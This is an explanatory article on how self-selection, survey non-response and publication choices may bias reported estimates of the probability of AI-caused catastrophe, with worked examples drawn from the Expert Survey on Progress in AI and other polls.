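# Self-selection and response bias in reported probabilities of AI catastrophe

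## What the reported probabilities are and where selection can enter

A catastrophe probability, or "p(doom)", is a person's stated estimate of the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. In surveys, interviews and essays, AI researchers, forecasters, laboratory employees and commentators have given estimates ranging from well under 1 percent to 70 percent.

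The people who report these probabilities are not a random sample. Self-selection occurs when people choose, for reasons linked to their opinions, whether to join a group or a sample. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has more reason than most to work on AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from doing harm), to fill in a questionnaire about the future of AI, and to give a journalist a number. If this happens often enough, the average reported probability will differ from the average among informed people in general.

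### What a stated probability refers to

Two people who both answer "10 percent" may have different events in mind. Geoffrey Irving (2026), who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers about a broader event, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which also covers a future where people survive but never regain control of it. A consistent person's answer to the broader question must be at least as high as their answer about extinction, but how much higher it should be is unclear. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods that she does not know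 how much of respondents' probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence points to a small share.

Other researchers ask about less severe outcomes. In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report. In late 2025 MIT researchers questioned a panel of 272 experts using a far wider definition, which covered more than one million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 risk categories more than 10 percent likely to cause harm on that scale by 2030. A single large hurricane can cost US$100 billion, so these figures are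 not comparable with Irving's.

Time limits matter as much. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), gave his time limit as "within the next decade" in the article and "this decade" in the summary above it. The first period ends in 2036 and the second in about 2030, so the second implies more than twice the risk per year. Irving gave no date. If a 10 percent risk recurred in each of seven decades, the total would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent, and Hubinger's and Irving's estimates would be nearly the same. But neither has claimed that the risk is constant, and many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger to fall within a short period.

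Some estimates are also conditional. According to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His overall probability would depend on how likely he thinks that condition is and how high he puts the risk otherwise. If, for example, he thought the condition 60 percent likely and put the risk at 10 percent otherwise, his overall figure would be 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10, or 46 percent. Grace and colleagues also ask respondents, in one question, to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents who doubt this have to set the doubt aside, which will usually raise their answers.

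Definitions account for only some of the spread between groups. Grace and colleagues summarise a 2022 study in which 88 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, gave a median of 0.38 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts in the same study gave 3 percent. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5 percent to the broader event with no deadline. The difference in definition could by itself explain the gap between 3 and 5 percent, but not the gap between 0.38 and 3 percent, because the superforecasters and the AI experts answered the same question.

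### From a probability to a scale estimate

A scale estimate is an estimate of how much harm a problem threatens. For AI catastrophe it is the probability multiplied by the badness of the outcome:

scale = p × B

The scale is p times B, where p is the probability of catastrophe and B is how bad it would be, in a unit such as deaths, lost years of life, or lost future generations. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and assuming all of them would die, a probability of 10 percent gives 800 million expected deaths and a probability of 5 percent gives 400 million. Anyone who decides that selection has doubled the reported probabilities should therefore halve their estimate of the scale, whether they count trillions of future people or none.

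The formula only works if p and B describe the same event. Suppose a respondent's 10 percent consists of 3 points for extinction and 7 points for permanent disempowerment, and the estimator considers disempowerment half as bad as extinction. The scale is then 0.03B + 0.07 × 0.5B, or 0.065B, where B is the badness of extinction. Treating the whole 10 percent as extinction would overstate the scale by about half, even with a perfect sample of respondents.

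### Where selection can occur

Selection occurs when people decide to enter the field, when they decide to answer a survey, and when others decide whose estimates to publish.

Entry into the field comes first in time. The writer of Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risk (extinction or comparable ruin) and have nearly monopolised the term "AI safety". An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Take 1,000 machine learning graduates, of whom 200 are worried and give a catastrophe probability of 20 percent, while 800 are unworried and give 2 percent. Their average is 5.6 percent. If one in ten of the worried graduates goes into AI safety and one in a hundred of the others does, the field gains 20 worried people and 8 unworried ones, and their average is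 14.9 percent. A survey of all 28 would produce that figure even if everyone replied. (So would a field whose work made people worried after they joined, which is a different process.)

Surveys add their own selection. Organisers start with a sampling frame, the list of people they could invite. If the frame is a conference's list of authors, it leaves out engineers who train models at a company and never publish, and sending reminders to invitees will not add those engineers' opinions. The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Unit non-response is when an invited person does not take the survey at all. Item non-response is when a respondent skips a question or leaves before reaching it.

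Response bias is the gap between the average answer of the people who respond and the average that everyone invited would have given. Its size depends on the response ratio, which is how many times more likely worried people are to answer than unworried people. Suppose the organisers invite 1,000 people, of whom 400 are worried and would put the probability of extinction at 20 percent, and 600 are unworried and would put it at 2 percent. The average across everyone invited is 9.2 percent. If 20 percent of the worried people and 10 percent of the unworried people answer, the response ratio is 2. The organisers receive 80 worried answers and 60 unworried ones, for a response rate of 14 percent and an average of 12.3 percent, so the response bias is 3.1 points. If ten of the unworried respondents then skip the question on extinction, this item non-response raises the average to 13.1 percent.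 If both groups had instead answered at the same 14 percent rate and nobody had skipped the question, the average would have been 9.2 percent even with 860 people missing, so a low response rate makes bias possible but does not create it by itself.

Finally, publication selection means that some estimates are published or quoted more often than others because of their size or their author. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covered the project. The article reports Irving's 50 percent and an estimate of at least 10 percent from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The makers acknowledge that they approached people through their own contacts, that mainly people with something to say agreed,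 and that safety team members are over-represented.

Published estimates can also reappear as apparently new evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a question from Grace's survey. The researchers caution that the answers are not independent judgments and probably echo training data, including published polls of experts. Treating the models' 10 percent as a further opinion would in effect count the human surveys twice.

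### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Much of the argument about response bias concerns one series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its sampling frame consists of researchers who published at leading AI venues the year before. In 2022 the team contacted those who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. From 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. Most of these academic and industrial researchers do not work on safety, so selection into the safety field affects the survey much less than it would a poll of safety organisations. However, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's report on the 2024 round, the team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies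 publish less and less at the six venues.

Respondents receive one of three versions of the extinction question at random. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another asks about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third adds a 100-year limit. Every respondent also gets a question, conditional on high-level machine intelligence, about how likely various long-run outcomes are, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the loss-of-control version drew a median of 10 percent and the general version 5 percent, although losing control is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome. Different people answered the two versions, but the reversal suggests how far wording alone can move answers.

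| Round | Venues | Answers | Response rate | Median, general question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 10% |

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 responded. The reported response rate of 15 percent implies that about 18,500 researchers were counted as contacted; presumably the other messages bounced. Unit non-response was therefore about 15,700 people. Item non-response was small by comparison, since 2,650 of the 2,778 respondents finished the survey, compared with only 536 of 738 in 2022. Far fewer people answered any one question than took the survey (149 answered the general extinction question in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023), but this is mostly because questions were randomly allocated among respondents, not because people declined to answer.

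AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports invitations to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 answers. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The response rate fell from 15 percent to 10 percent in the round in which the median doubled. The median could have doubled because unworried researchers stopped responding or because researchers became more worried. The doubling also makes the shift in answers look larger than it was. Across the three versions of the extinction question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent rose from about 47 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2024. Because many people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5 percent to 10 percent once more than half of respondents give at least 10 percent. Grace and colleagues looked for response bias in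 the 2022 and 2023 rounds and found none that would change the results much.

In 2024, the mean answer to the general question was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent. The mean was higher because some answers were far above the median, while none could be more than 10 points below it. For example, ten invented respondents who answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 80 percent have a median of 10 and a mean of 18.3. If the last respondent answers 40 instead of 80, the mean drops to 14.3 and the median stays at 10.

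The actual answers are skewed in the same way. Across all three versions, the mean was 18.2 percent, and 26 percent of respondents gave at least 25 percent. The 49 percent who answered below 10 percent contributed at most 4.9 points to that mean, so the rest contributed at least 13.3. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent while the median stayed at 5. A few extra respondents who are almost certain of catastrophe can therefore raise the mean noticeably without changing the median. In an estimate of the problem's scale, using the 2024 mean instead of the median makes the problem look nearly twice as large.

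## The view that selection inflates the published figures

The average reported probability will be too high if people with low estimates are missing from the sample, even if every respondent answers honestly and reasons carefully. Some of the people who think this has inflated the published figures work on existential risk themselves and consider it a serious problem. They expect their colleagues to give higher estimates than equally intelligent and well-informed people who were not selected for thinking the risk substantial.

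### Entering the field

Working in AI safety usually means giving up another career, and people who think the risk is negligible have little reason to do that. In the summer of 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman did so because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone. With only the first reason, he could have gone into almost any other field.

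People do not have to be worried to enter the field. Gowers, also a mathematician, joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. But if worried people are even a few times more likely to enter, specialists will on average be more worried than their former classmates, much as philosophers of religion are more likely to believe in God than other philosophers.

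Critics often cite a 2008 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, as an early example. The institute questioned people attending its conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19 percent from all causes and 5 percent from AI. Critics object that the respondents found such risks important enough to attend a conference about them. The survey report itself mentions a second source of inflation, unpacking bias, which is the tendency to give a higher total when a question lists possible causes separately.

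Most of those attending the 2008 conference worked on asteroids, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and other dangers rather than on AI. They shared a readiness to take catastrophes seriously, which may or may not carry over to AI. Nobody put the same questions to similar academics who did not attend, so there is no comparison group. The machine learning researchers who answered AI Impacts' general question in 2022 also gave a median of 5 percent, but their question covered a broader outcome and had no deadline. A broader question should draw higher answers, which suggests that the conference audience was more worried. However, the researchers answered after 14 more years of progress in AI, which may have raised their estimates. The 2008 survey therefore suggests a plausible direction for the bias but can't be used to estimate its size.

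The MIT panel of 272 experts is a more recent case with better documentation. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, define an expert as someone with knowledge, experience or research "related to identifying, assessing, or addressing harms" from AI. To qualify, a person needed one of two things:

- at least two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI research laboratory, a governance or safety organisation, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or a university position with a focus on AI governance or risk
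- at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk

A machine learning professor who thinks AI risk is overblown, and so has never published on it, would fail both tests. An engineer at an AI laboratory could pass the first without any interest in risk, so the rules do not exclude all unworried people.

Recruitment added more self-selection. The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and put up a public form where anyone could nominate themselves. It could track responses only for the first two channels, where 163 of 826 invited people (20 percent) completed the survey. If the team counted those 163 on the same basis as the 272 panellists, the other 109 (40 percent) came through channels with no known response rate. Panellists then rated only the risks on which they claimed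 expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists may be especially concerned about their own area. However, when all panellists picked their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth, while the people with expertise in that risk rated its severity only 20th of 24. Concern and severity are different measures, so this is only weak evidence that specialists do not always give the highest ratings.

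Comparing the panel's estimates with those from forecasting tournaments can't show how biased the panel was, because the tournaments set a far higher threshold for catastrophe. The panel gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, whereas the tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for AI catastrophes by the same year. The tournaments counted only catastrophes with around 800 million deaths or more. The difference in thresholds could account for most of the gap, and the study's data can't separate its effect from that of selection.

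### Answering the survey

AI Impacts' surveys mostly avoid selection into the safety field, so their critics focus on the response rates of 17, 15 and 10 percent. They point out that the leading medical journals *JAMA* and the *BMJ* ask for rates above 60 and 65 percent, respectively.

The worst case shows the reason for such thresholds. In 2023 about 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent on the extinction questions. With a response rate of 15 percent, those people made up 7 percent of everyone invited. The other 85 percent of invitees could all have answered below 10 percent, or all at or above it, so the true share lay somewhere between 7 and 92 percent. A response rate of 60 percent would have narrowed the range to between 28 and 68 percent. The extremes are unlikely, and the true share could be either above or below 47 percent. The low response rate therefore leaves room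 for a large error, but it is no reason to think the result is too high.

To argue that selection inflates the figures, critics must also claim that unworried researchers are less likely to open the survey. They find this obvious, since many AI researchers seem unconcerned about catastrophe and people ignore questionnaires on subjects they consider silly. The evidence is mostly impressionistic. One critic relied on conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom found the results out of line with the level of concern among friends and colleagues, who are also a selected sample.

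Critics also argue that invitees can guess the survey's subject from who runs it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and has come to treat AI as a threat to human existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, told the magazine that some people in the AI community are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on extinction. Researchers who distrust the movement might delete the invitation, and they probably assign lower probabilities to catastrophe than most.

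Katja Grace replied that she could do little about the charge that the team are effective altruists. She said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. Her reply is relevant to whether the team slanted the questions, but a suspicious invitee would not have known any of this when deciding whether to answer.

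Scientific American interviewed three of the invited researchers, only one of whom took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, saying that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. His refusal is a clear case of the selection that critics describe. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also did not take part, but only because she does not generally answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspects that the respondents are disproportionately junior people, who get less email or have a stronger wish to be heard. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered, although he considers the questions about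 extinction "baseless speculation", and later regretted it.

One sceptic stayed away because of his views, one invitee stayed away for lack of time, and one sceptic took part. Three people whom a journalist chose to interview cannot establish a response ratio, but Dietterich's case does show that scepticism can lead an invitee to decline. For that to happen, invitees must see or guess the questions before deciding, but AI Impacts presented the survey as one about progress in AI.

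Some of the other complaints in the article are unrelated to response bias. Mitchell objected that the team did not invite authors from FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI and ethics, a criticism of the sampling frame. Researchers who publish there might be less worried about extinction than others, because many of them concentrate on present harms such as discrimination, but nobody has measured this. Dietterich's remark that few respondents carry out a careful risk analysis would apply even if everyone invited had responded.

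### The 162 respondents

Another criticism is that a single figure can come from very few people. In 2022, 738 researchers took the survey, but only 162 answered one of its questions about extinction. The response rate of 17 percent implies that the team contacted about 4,300 people, so critics could say that fewer than 4 percent of them produced a result that journalists attributed to AI researchers in general.

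The number is low because the survey assigned question versions at random, so the 162 respondents had no tendency to be more worried than the full 738. Any response bias among the 738 also affects the 162, but the small number adds none, and the relevant response rate is still 17 percent.

A small random group makes the result less precise. If half of 162 people give a probability of at least 10 percent, the margin of error on that share is about 8 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 points for 738 people. This error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it.

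Critics have a better argument about the 202 people who started the 2022 survey but did not finish it. Random assignment cannot correct for respondents who leave before reaching their question, and people unworried about AI may have quit sooner. But the 2023 round had a far lower dropout rate and larger groups, and its median was again 5 percent, so the small groups and dropouts of 2022 do not seem to have distorted the median much.

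### Publishing a number

A person who puts the risk at 0.1 percent has little reason to write an essay about it, and a journalist has little reason to report the figure. Readers add to the selection when they look for estimates from people who have thought hard about the subject. This is sensible, but capable researchers who decided early on that the risk was small have usually moved on to other work. They may never produce an estimate, and if they did, readers would probably discount it as a non-expert's opinion.

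Public lists of estimates are subject to the same selection. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* draws on interviews, surveys, social media posts and public statements. It flags people who lead or co-founded companies building frontier AI, and warns against direct comparison because conditions, time limits and definitions of "doom" vary. The warning does not cover people who are absent because they never gave a number. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, declined to state a probability, calling such estimates "just guessing", but said the risk is "not zero". The same article gives figures of 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton and about 25 percent for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an average of its numbers would leave Ibrahim out. She did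 sign the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so people without a published number may still be worried.

Less worried people can also fail to reach the public after they have agreed to speak. In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asked for a recorded conversation with a well-known scientist, and in January 2025 he and Gowers recorded three hours. The recording never appeared, so the public heard one fewer moderate voice. Gowers thinks this was probably because he took the risk far less seriously than Yudkowsky did and, more importantly, because he offered only basic arguments that didn't interest Yudkowsky. There were also technical problems with the sound.

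News coverage in September 2026 favoured alarming estimates. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and his thread on X received more than 170 million views within days, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Marcus Williams of OpenAI published their estimates the same week. Some coverage made the figures sound more dramatic than the original statements.

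CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger's post, which gives the time limit as "within the next decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) brings the deadline forward to 2030 and mentions the next football World Cup. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that Hubinger was giving a personal view and later described the risk from current models as low.

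Williams gave his 70 percent when someone asked him to put a percentage on the danger. The Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* reports that his estimate assumed no regulation and no slowdown, and that he added that both were still quite possible. Its headline gives only the 70 percent and the three years.

Geoffrey Irving was no longer laboratory staff when he gave his estimate of about 50 percent. He had left the UK AI Security Institute, where he was chief scientist, and now holds the same post at an organisation called Resolution. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report based on the British *Express*, includes his explanation of the number. Some years earlier he had concluded that the risk was between 10 and 90 percent and that he could not narrow the range. He later decided that the honest course was to take the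 middle. The geometric mean of 10 and 90 percent is 30 percent, so averaging them that way would have produced a much less striking figure from the same beliefs. In his October essay Irving repeated that he was not claiming precision.

The same thing happened to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported his view that there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November he put the chance that AI misalignment would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year at "maybe 20 percent", and said that developing AI as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026)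 opened by describing a coin toss as perhaps the best odds of avoiding a takeover "over the next year or so". This applies the one-year limit to the higher figure and omits the condition that AI is developed as fast as possible.

These changes made the reported danger more immediate or less conditional, which supports the critics' view that published figures err upward. Readers can correct these reporting errors by checking the original statements, but they can't correct for estimates that were never published, because nobody knows how many people hold one. The median of Hubinger's, Irving's and Williams's figures is 50 percent, while the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose answers no editor selected, gave a median of 10 percent. Some of that gap must come from differences in the questions, and some from the fact that Hubinger, Irving and Williams all work on safety.

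Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford who has written a book on prediction, doubts the figures for reasons other than selection. She told The Irish Times that people's desires influence their predictions, and that for some the warnings may be "a marketing strategy, at least in part". Wishful thinking and marketing would distort the answers even in a perfect sample. She thinks the superforecasters' low figure is probably closer to the truth than those of more worried forecasters, but also that the wide spread of predictions shows how little anyone knows. Her preference for the lower figure is a judgment about who forecasts well, so it does not measure selection either.

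### How the effects add up

The same group can be selected three times, when people enter the field, when they answer a survey and when their estimates are published. In the invented example of 1,000 machine learning graduates, 20 worried and 8 unworried people entered AI safety. Their average estimate was 14.9 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for all the graduates. If worried staff are also twice as likely to answer a survey, the average among respondents rises to 17.0 percent. If journalists are then three times as likely to quote a worried respondent as an unworried one, the average of the quoted estimates is 18.9 percent.

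Most of the increase occurs at entry to the field, because the average cannot exceed the worried group's own 20 percent and so each later step can raise it less. A survey of all 1,000 graduates would avoid that first step, and with the same response ratio of 2 its average would be 8.0 percent, compared with 5.6 percent if everyone responded. The argument about careers is therefore strongest against lists of safety researchers' estimates and much weaker against AI Impacts' surveys, where critics must rely mainly on the response ratio.

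## The view that the expert surveys survive their low response rates

Katja Grace and her co-authors accept that a low response rate leaves room for bias, but they think it very unlikely that an excess of worried researchers among the respondents explains the results. In an FAQ on the surveys' methods, which AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025, Grace argues that invitees could hardly tell that the survey dealt with catastrophe, that nearly everyone who started it finished, and that people with little interest in the subject gave the same median as everyone else. She wrote this before the 2024 results came out, so her figures support the 2023 median of 5 percent better than the 2024 median of 10 percent.

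Critics compare the 15 percent response rate with the 60 percent that medical journals ask for, while Grace compares it with the rates of other online surveys. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, and about 10 percent for surveys with more than 20,000 invitees. O'Donovan and colleagues, who recruited AI researchers in a similar way for a 2025 study, reached 4 percent. These comparisons show that Grace's team did well for a survey of this kind, but not that its respondents were representative, because other large surveys may be biased too.

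### The invitation

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the six venues and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. They wrote to researchers individually, sending an advance notice, then an invitation with a private link, then at least four reminders. A public link would have let people with strong views recruit their friends. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

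They also offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. They first tested the offer on two pilot groups, each with 5 percent of the addresses, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

The vague wording should lower the response ratio, because people can't decide whether to respond based on their views about extinction if they don't know that the survey covers it. This is why Paul Christiano would be surprised by a response ratio as high as 2. The money should bring in people who don't care about the subject. It probably attracts doctoral students more than well-paid engineers, but that would distort the results only if income and opinions about AI were linked.

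However, the invitation named some of the researchers and their affiliations (the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the University of Bonn), and it linked to earlier rounds. Grace replies that the linked pages do not emphasise extinction. The abstract of the 2016 paper covers only when AI will reach various milestones. She also doubts that many invitees around the world know who she is. In the 2024 round, four respondents mentioned "Katja" in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. But these comments came only from people who took the survey, so they can't show how many others recognised her name and deleted the email.

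Grace and colleagues acknowledge that invitees are increasingly likely to know the survey, because earlier rounds were widely publicized and many researchers have already taken one. The vague wording therefore protects each new round a little less than the last.

Grace draws better evidence from the results. In 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown, the response rate was somewhat higher and the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was already 5 percent. In 2023, researchers from the four newly added conferences and journals, who were less likely to have been invited before, held similar opinions to those from the original two. Grace also expects people who studied in the United States to be more likely to recognise the team than people who studied in Asia. If recognition had raised the estimates, the US-educated respondents should have given higher ones. But the median on the extinction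 questions was 5 percent for respondents who had studied in North America and 10 percent for those who had studied in Asia.

A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues fits this account less well. They asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML about the same five kinds of long-run outcome, and 524 of 2,652 people (20 percent) took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 2 percent. Grace's team found 5 percent at the same two conferences in 2016 and again in 2022. Researchers may have worried less in 2019 than before or after, or earlier questions in the questionnaire may have influenced their answers. Zhang's invitation may also have drawn a different mix of people. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but the gap shows that surveys of this population do not always produce a median of 5 percent.

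### The logo trial

In 2022 Grace sent out invitations with different logos and affiliations to see which got more responses. She tried combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit known for its warnings about smarter-than-human AI), as well as none of them. Each combination of logos drew a response rate of 8 to 9 percent, before further reminders roughly doubled it. Among the affiliations, the response rate was especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute, which Grace attributes to chance.

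She says this was not a careful experiment. She sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, and focused on the versions that seemed to be working. She thinks she would still have noticed if the logos of the two organisations linked to AI risk had clearly encouraged people to take part.

Even a careful trial of this kind would miss the most important effect, a change in who responds. In the earlier example, 400 worried invitees would give a probability of 20 percent and 600 unworried ones would give 2 percent. With a neutral logo, 8.5 percent of each group responds, which gives 34 worried and 51 unworried respondents and an average of 9.2 percent. With the logo of an organisation known for its warnings, 48 worried and 37 unworried people respond. The response rate is still 8.5 percent, but the average rises to 12.2 percent. To detect such a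 change, Grace would have to compare the probabilities that people gave under each logo, but she reports only the response rates.

### People who opened the survey and left

In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them (15 percent) left without answering anything. Those 492 could see at most three pages without answering a question, and only the third mentioned human extinction. AI Impacts counts the other 2,778 as respondents because they answered at least one question. Its figure of 95 percent who "finished" appears to mean people who saw the last question, and they could have skipped earlier ones. On average, though, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. Even the most frequently skipped question, about when machines will be able to do the job of an AI researcher, had a 90 percent answer rate.

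Grace works through a worst case in which the 5 percent of respondents who never reached the end of the survey were the least worried of all, and the least worried 5 percent of the rest skipped the question about extinction. The median of the whole group would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received. The answer at that percentile is 5 percent, the same as the median of the answers received.

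Her calculation leaves out the 492 people who answered nothing, but it can be extended to them. In 2023, 2,704 people answered the question about long-run outcomes, and 57.8 percent of them, about 1,563 people, gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent. If all of the other 566 people who opened the survey had answered below 5 percent, that share would have dropped to 47.8 percent and the median would have fallen just below 5 percent. The median stays at 5 percent if at least 72 of the 566, or 13 percent, would have answered 5 percent or more. This is very likely, so people who left early can hardly have distorted the median.

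Most nonrespondents never opened the survey. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 15,189 (82 percent) did not open it, and critics suspect that unworried researchers are over-represented among them. Grace replies that if people often stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, many others should have left when they reached those questions, and almost nobody did.

This is some evidence, but the $50 weakens it, because it gives sceptics who have started the survey a financial reason to put up with a few annoying questions. Tim van Erven, the Amsterdam researcher who called the questions about extinction speculation, took part anyway. Choosing whether to finish the survey is also different from choosing whether to start it, so a low dropout rate among people who started is weak evidence of why others ignored the email.

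### Respondents compared with non-respondents

Grace and colleagues could not ask non-respondents for their opinions, so they used public information to compare them with respondents. They drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and compared their gender, region, seniority and place of work. The table lists the groups that took part less often than others. The base rate is the overall response rate of 15 percent.

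| Group | Participation in 2023 | Answers of those who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5% on extinction, the same as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% of the base rate | 59% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents |
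| People in Asia | 84% of the base rate | Median of 10% on extinction among those who had studied in Asia |

In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues described the first two figures differently, as 61 and 66 percent of the base rate. The change makes little difference, because by the earlier wording about 9 percent of industry researchers responded, and by the later wording nearly 10 percent did.

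Women's lower participation shifts the results only slightly from what a full response would have given. About 10 percent of the people sampled were women. If they responded at two thirds of the base rate, they made up about 6.6 percent of respondents. Even if men's average estimate were 10 percentage points higher than women's, their underrepresentation would raise the overall average by only about a third of a point.

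The lower response rate among people who studied in Asia works in the opposite direction. They made up about 39 percent of those with a known region who answered the question about when machines will outperform people at every task. They responded at 84 percent of the base rate, so they should have made up about 46 percent. If their average estimate of catastrophe were 5 points higher than other people's, the published average would be too low by a little over a third of a point. With these assumed gaps, the two errors would roughly cancel.

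Differences in seniority may have biased the results somewhat. Margaret Mitchell suspected that the respondents were disproportionately junior, and at least by citation count they were. Grace's team found that seniority had little effect on opinions, which is true for citations but less clear for time spent in the field. The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5 percent chance was 58 percent overall, 54 percent among people with at least five years in their current field, 51 percent among those with at least ten, and 48 percent among those with at least twenty. The median for the last group was therefore below 5 percent. The paper does not give the size of these groups, so part of the decline may be chance, but veterans seem to be somewhat less worried and, if they resemble highly cited researchers, less likely to answer.

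More generally, this method can only find bias that follows the characteristics the team looked up. The response bias in an average has two sources, which can be written as

bias = Σ (r − s) × M + Σ s × (M − T)

where the sums run over the groups (for example, men and women), r is a group's share of respondents, s is its share of everyone invited, M is the average answer of its respondents, and T is the average answer that all its invited members would have given. The comparison with non-respondents supplies r and s, and the answers supply M. Nobody knows T. If worried women are twice as likely to answer as unworried women, and the same is true of men, then r equals s for both groups and the comparison will find nothing wrong, however large the bias.

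### People who had hardly thought about the subject

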